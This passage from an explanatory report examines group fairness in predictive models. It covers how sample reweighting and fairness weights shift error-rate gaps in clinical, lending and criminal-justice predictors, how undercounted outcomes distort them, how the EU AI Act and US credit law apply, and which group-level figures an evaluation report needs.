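| Boosted trees | 26.8 points | 3.2 points |
| Neural network | 28.3 points | 4.3 points |

The original gaps were far larger than the difference in base rates (60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients left early). The models predicted poorly, so many patients' predicted risks were probably close to the threshold, where a small shift changes many classifications. This would explain both the large gaps and why modest weights closed most of the gap.

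Wang and colleagues found that the gaps often narrowed because errors rose in at least one group. Among patients who left early, the unweighted models had also identified a larger share of Black patients than of white patients, by 22 to 25 percentage points. Lowering Black patients' predicted risks reduces their false alarms but should also make the models miss more of those who need support. If a positive prediction brings help with transport or a counselling appointment, this change could do more harm than good.

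The weights also did not always narrow the gap in false positive rates between patients over 55 and younger patients, although Wang and colleagues describe a reduction. The gap fell from 10.8 to 2.6 points with logistic regression and from 8.7 to 0.4 with the random forest, but it rose from 5.3 to 7.5 with boosted trees and from 4.4 to 7.4 with the neural network.

Evaluators should check both false positives and missed cases, because reducing the gap between groups in one can widen the gap in the other. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (2026), the original pneumonia model gave women more false positives than men. Equal sampling of the sexes, combined with adversarial training, reduced that excess, but pneumonia detection improved more for men, so the gap in missed cases widened. The gap in overall ranking performance narrowed, mostly because of the adversarial training. Women were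 43% of the training set, so equal sampling weighted each woman's image only about 1.3 times as heavily as a man's.

### When records undercount one group's cases

Measured error rates depend on the accuracy of the recorded outcomes. Suppose 15% of the majority and 20% of the minority have a condition, but doctors diagnose 80% of the majority's cases and only 40% of the minority's. The recorded base rates are then 12% and 8%, which reverses the true order. A predictor that reproduces the records perfectly has a measured error of zero in both groups but misses 20% of the majority's true cases and 60% of the minority's.

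Kamiran and Calders' weights would help the minority here, but not enough. If the minority is 20% of the population, the weights raise its log-odds by 0.37, but correcting its recorded base rate from 8% to the true 20% takes an increase of 1.06. The weights also slightly lower the majority's log-odds, even though the majority's recorded base rate is also too low.

In the United States, women from racial and ethnic minorities are less likely to receive screening and follow-up care for postpartum depression, as Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*. A model that learns from diagnoses and prescriptions can therefore underestimate their risk. In one such model, reweighting raised the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.31 to 0.79 and changed the difference in true positive rates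 from −19 to +2 percentage points, according to *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022).

Wong and colleagues used a different outcome and got the opposite result. Their hospital in Los Angeles routinely screens patients after delivery, so the team predicted screening questionnaire results for 19,430 patients. Minority patients were more likely to screen positive.

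| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, minority minus white | +23.8 points | +2.2 points |
| False negative rate, minority minus white | −18.4 points | +1.8 points |

The figures are averages over several models, and "white" means non-Hispanic white patients. Reweighting almost equalised the false negative rates, but it removed an advantage for the groups that the health system already tends to miss. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighting could bring back bias against these groups.

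Ionescu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the accuracy of the records. In their simulations, which assumed accurate records, the weights caused more missed cases in the higher-risk minority. But if a group's base rate looks low only because doctors miss its cases, the weights can partly correct the error. A developer cannot tell from the recorded outcomes alone which situation applies.

Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, tried to allow for under-recording when they prepared a postpartum depression model for hospital use. Their hospital's recorded rate in 2019 was 9.8%, which they thought probably reflected treatment rather than illness, so they also calculated the weights with a published rate of 1 in 7. By the log-odds formula, this raises everyone's log-odds by about 0.43. But both versions give white and non-white patients the same base rate in the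 weighted data, which is correct only if their true rates are equal. Liu and colleagues eventually removed race from the model without reweighting, which gave the best combination of performance and fairness measures.

Changing the outcome a model predicts can be more effective than changing the weights in its loss. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) describes an insurance algorithm that used future medical costs as a proxy for medical need, which disadvantaged Black patients. When researchers had the algorithm predict future illness instead, the share of Black patients it identified for extra help rose significantly.

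Developers can also measure the undercount directly. *Prenatal Depression and Symptom Severity by Maternal Race and Ethnicity* (2025) counts a patient as having undiagnosed depression if her questionnaire score is high but her records contain no diagnosis. Comparing the rate of undiagnosed depression across groups shows where diagnoses are missing. Questionnaires are imperfect too. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

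### Lending and its later effects

When a lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant goes without credit and the lender loses a profit. Lending to someone who defaults costs the lender much more and also damages the borrower's credit score. Because loans change borrowers' later prospects, a policy that looks best on past data may not remain best after a lender adopts it.

Valdrighi and colleagues study this effect with a model of two rounds of lending.

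1. The lender sets a score threshold for each group by minimising (1 − λ) × its own loss + λ × unfairness, where λ is the fairness weight. Unfairness is either the higher of the two groups' rejection rates or the difference between them.
2. Repayment raises a borrower's score, and default lowers it. Refusal may lower it or leave it unchanged.
3. The lender applies the same thresholds to the new scores. Valdrighi and colleagues compare policies by the lender's loss and the unfairness in this second round.

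An applicant with a 5/6 chance of repaying is at the lender's break-even point, so a first loan makes no profit on average. If repaying it raises the chance of repaying the next loan to 90%, the second loan earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the applicant defaults on the first loan, the lender refuses the second and loses nothing more. The expected second-round profit from approving this applicant is therefore 5/6 × 0.4, or about 0.33, compared with zero for refusing. Accepting slightly riskier applicants can bring the lender a similar gain.

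The result requires that approving break-even applicants from the disadvantaged group leave them, on average, in a state that costs the lender less than the state they would be in if refused. With the cost ratio above, this is true whenever repaying one loan makes repaying the next more likely. If unfairness is measured as the higher rejection rate, some positive fairness weight then does at least as well as zero on both second-round measures, and better on one.

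If unfairness means the difference in rejection rates, the lender may also raise the advantaged group's threshold. The gain from the disadvantaged group must then exceed the extra loss from the advantaged group, and the disadvantaged group must not end up with the lower rejection rate.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the theory on credit scores and repayment rates for Black and white Americans from a 2007 Federal Reserve report. They simulated 500,000 applicants and assumed that a default lowers a score by 150 points and a refusal lowers it by 50. Without a fairness weight, the threshold for Black applicants was about 655. The table gives results when unfairness is defined as the higher rejection rate. The last column follows from the assumed score changes.

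| Rise in score after repayment | Fairness weights below this did worse | Black applicants' threshold at that weight | Chance of repayment at which a loan leaves the expected score unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 80% |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 67% |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 50% |

The threshold for white applicants did not change at these weights. When unfairness was defined as the difference in rejection rates, and repayment added 75 points, the policy raised their threshold from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The loss on white applicants, who were 88% of the population, then outweighed the gain on Black applicants, and the lender did best with no fairness weight.

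The comparison leaves out the lender's losses in the first round. These are close to zero for a small reduction in the threshold, because the lender almost breaks even on the newly accepted applicants. They could be substantial for a reduction from 655 to 550, so a lender that counts both rounds might prefer a smaller change. The analysis also relies on assumed score changes and covers only one update of the scores.

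Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a gain for the lender may not benefit applicants. In one simulation, default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points, while repayment and refusal left it unchanged. They measured the lender's loss by accuracy, which also penalises refusing someone who would have repaid. As the fairness weight rose, more Black applicants received loans and defaulted, and their average chance of repaying later loans fell. The lender's accuracy improved because its later refusals of these applicants were more often correct. When refusals carried no penalty, this apparent gain disappeared.

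### Criminal justice

Ionescu and colleagues note that fairness in criminal justice may require attention to false positives, whereas in medicine they focus on missed cases. Outcome balancing does not prioritise false positives in criminal justice. In Zhao and colleagues' COMPAS experiment, it weighted a missed reoffence 1.14 times as heavily as a false alarm. Applying Blackstone's ratio to reoffending would instead weight a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed reoffence. Blackstone's maxim concerns guilt for a past crime, so a court would need a separate argument for using it in bail or parole decisions.

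Kamiran and Calders' weights have a different effect in criminal justice than in medicine, because a lower predicted risk benefits the defendant. With the COMPAS base rates of 52.9% for Black defendants and 40.0% for white defendants, the weights would shift the effective thresholds of a correctly specified model that takes race as an input from 50% for both groups to about 56% and 43%. Black defendants who would not reoffend would face fewer false alarms, and white defendants who would not reoffend would face more. A missed reoffence also harms a victim, and the defendants' group error rates do not measure that harm.

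Another problem is that data on reoffending usually record arrests rather than reoffending itself. Suppose 40% of both groups reoffend, but police arrest 90% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 36% and 24%. A predictor that fits these records well will overstate the difference between the groups, and weights that equalise the base rates would move its predictions in the right direction. If the groups' true reoffending rates differed and arrests reflected them accurately, the same weights would introduce an error.

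### Outcomes known only for some people

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether people reoffend while free only if it releases them. Suppose a bank approves 200 of 1,000 minority applicants, and 180 of them repay. The bank knows that 10% of its approvals were mistakes, but it doesn't know how many of the 800 people it refused would have repaid. If 10% of them would have repaid, the bank wrongly refused 80 of the 260 applicants who would repay a loan, or 31%. If half of them would have repaid, it wrongly refused 400 of 580, or 69%.

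Loan records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and group weights can't supply those missing outcomes. The weights can also be based on the wrong group sizes. If minority applicants are 20% of all applicants but 10% of those approved, inverse-frequency weights calculated from loan records give each approved minority applicant 9 times the weight of any other approved applicant, instead of the 4 times that weights based on all applicants would give.

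Valdrighi and colleagues' main cost scheme assigns no cost to a refusal, which avoids part of the problem. A lender can then calculate its loss from approved loans alone, but only for policies that approve nobody it previously refused. To evaluate a lower threshold, the lender needs outcomes for people below the old one. It could get them by approving some applicants at random, but more loans would default, harming both the lender and the borrowers who default. Valdrighi and colleagues illustrate the ethical objection to random decisions with the example of deciding bail by coin toss.

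### A different mix of groups

A predictor may be used on a population with a larger or smaller share of minority members than its training data. If the minority's share rises from 5% to 15%, model P's overall error rises from 5.8% to 9.4%, but model Q's rises only from 6.3% to 6.9%, because Q's error rates for the two groups are closer together. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) makes the general point that good performance in every group makes a predictor less sensitive to demographic change.

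A developer who knows the future mix of groups can weight the data to match it. If the minority share is 5% in the data and will be 15% in use, each minority member needs (15/5)/(85/95), or about 3.4 times, the weight of a majority member. Inverse-frequency weighting would make it 19 times. Neither weight is enough if the people within each group also change, as when a clinic starts seeing older minority patients.

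The share of people with the outcome, or base rate, can change too. Flores and colleagues propose a score that keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages net benefit over a range of base rates that experts consider plausible. The average weights base rates uniformly in log-odds, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight goes to base rates below 1 in 1,000. The score assumes that people with the same outcome still have similar inputs when the base rate changes.

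### Legal duties and limits

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as are some that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. Many medical devices that contain AI are also high-risk, under a separate part of the Act that covers regulated products.

Annex IV of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups on whom it is meant to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe performance for such groups "when appropriate". The Act does not set a maximum error gap or prescribe weights.

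Measuring error rates by group can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete them when it no longer needs them. Data on sex and age do not need this permission because they are not special categories of data.

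The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the deadline for the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027 and left their duties on data governance and risk management unchanged. The deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gained time. As of December 2026, the duties to report accuracy by group therefore do not yet apply to lenders or makers of medical devices.

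American credit law restricts how lenders collect and use data on group membership. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race or sex, among other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally prohibits lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, but requires them to ask for many home mortgages so that regulators can monitor lending. A credit card company may therefore lack the data it needs to calculate error rates for each group.

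Regulation B also generally prohibits lenders from considering race or sex in credit decisions. This makes group-aware predictors and separate thresholds for each group legally risky, and Valdrighi and colleagues warn of this risk for the thresholds in their own analysis. It is less clear how the prohibition applies to a model that uses group membership only to weight its training data.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled medical device software evaluate its performance in relevant subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Such guidance describes what the agency expects to see in an application and does not itself create a legal duty.

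### What an evaluation report needs

An evaluation report should give counts for each group and type of error so that readers can recalculate the error rates and apply their own cost ratio. For the hospital that predicts which patients will return within a month, the main table could look like this.

| | Majority | 95% interval | Minority | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 30 of 120 (25%) | 17% to 33% | 20 of 80 (25%) | 16% to 34% |
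| False positives | 34 of 680 (5%) | 3.4% to 6.6% | 6 of 120 (5%) | 1.1% to 8.9% |
| All errors | 64 of 800 (8%) | 6.1% to 9.9% | 26 of 200 (13%) | 8.3% to 17.7% |

The intervals use the standard error formula, which is only approximate when there are as few false positives as the minority's six. To compare a weighted model with an unweighted one, the evaluator also needs an interval for the difference between them. Pfohl and colleagues calculated such intervals by resampling the test patients 1,000 times and comparing the two models on each sample.

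*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) separates measures based on predicted risks from measures that depend on a threshold. The table covers only the threshold-based measures. If doctors will see the predicted risks, the report also needs to include each group's calibration.

The report should explain where the data came from, how the outcome was recorded, and which cases the records probably miss. For each group, it should give the number of people whose outcome is unknown, the group's share of the data, and its share of the people on whom the predictor will be used.

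The report should state the threshold, the cost ratio and any training weights, and give the reason for each. The hospital might write that it counted one missed return as equal to four false alarms in both groups because a follow-up call is cheap and a missed relapse is dangerous. If it also gave minority patients 2.5 times their ordinary weight in training, it should say whether it based that number on a judgment about harm, an expected change in the patient population, or only the size of the group.
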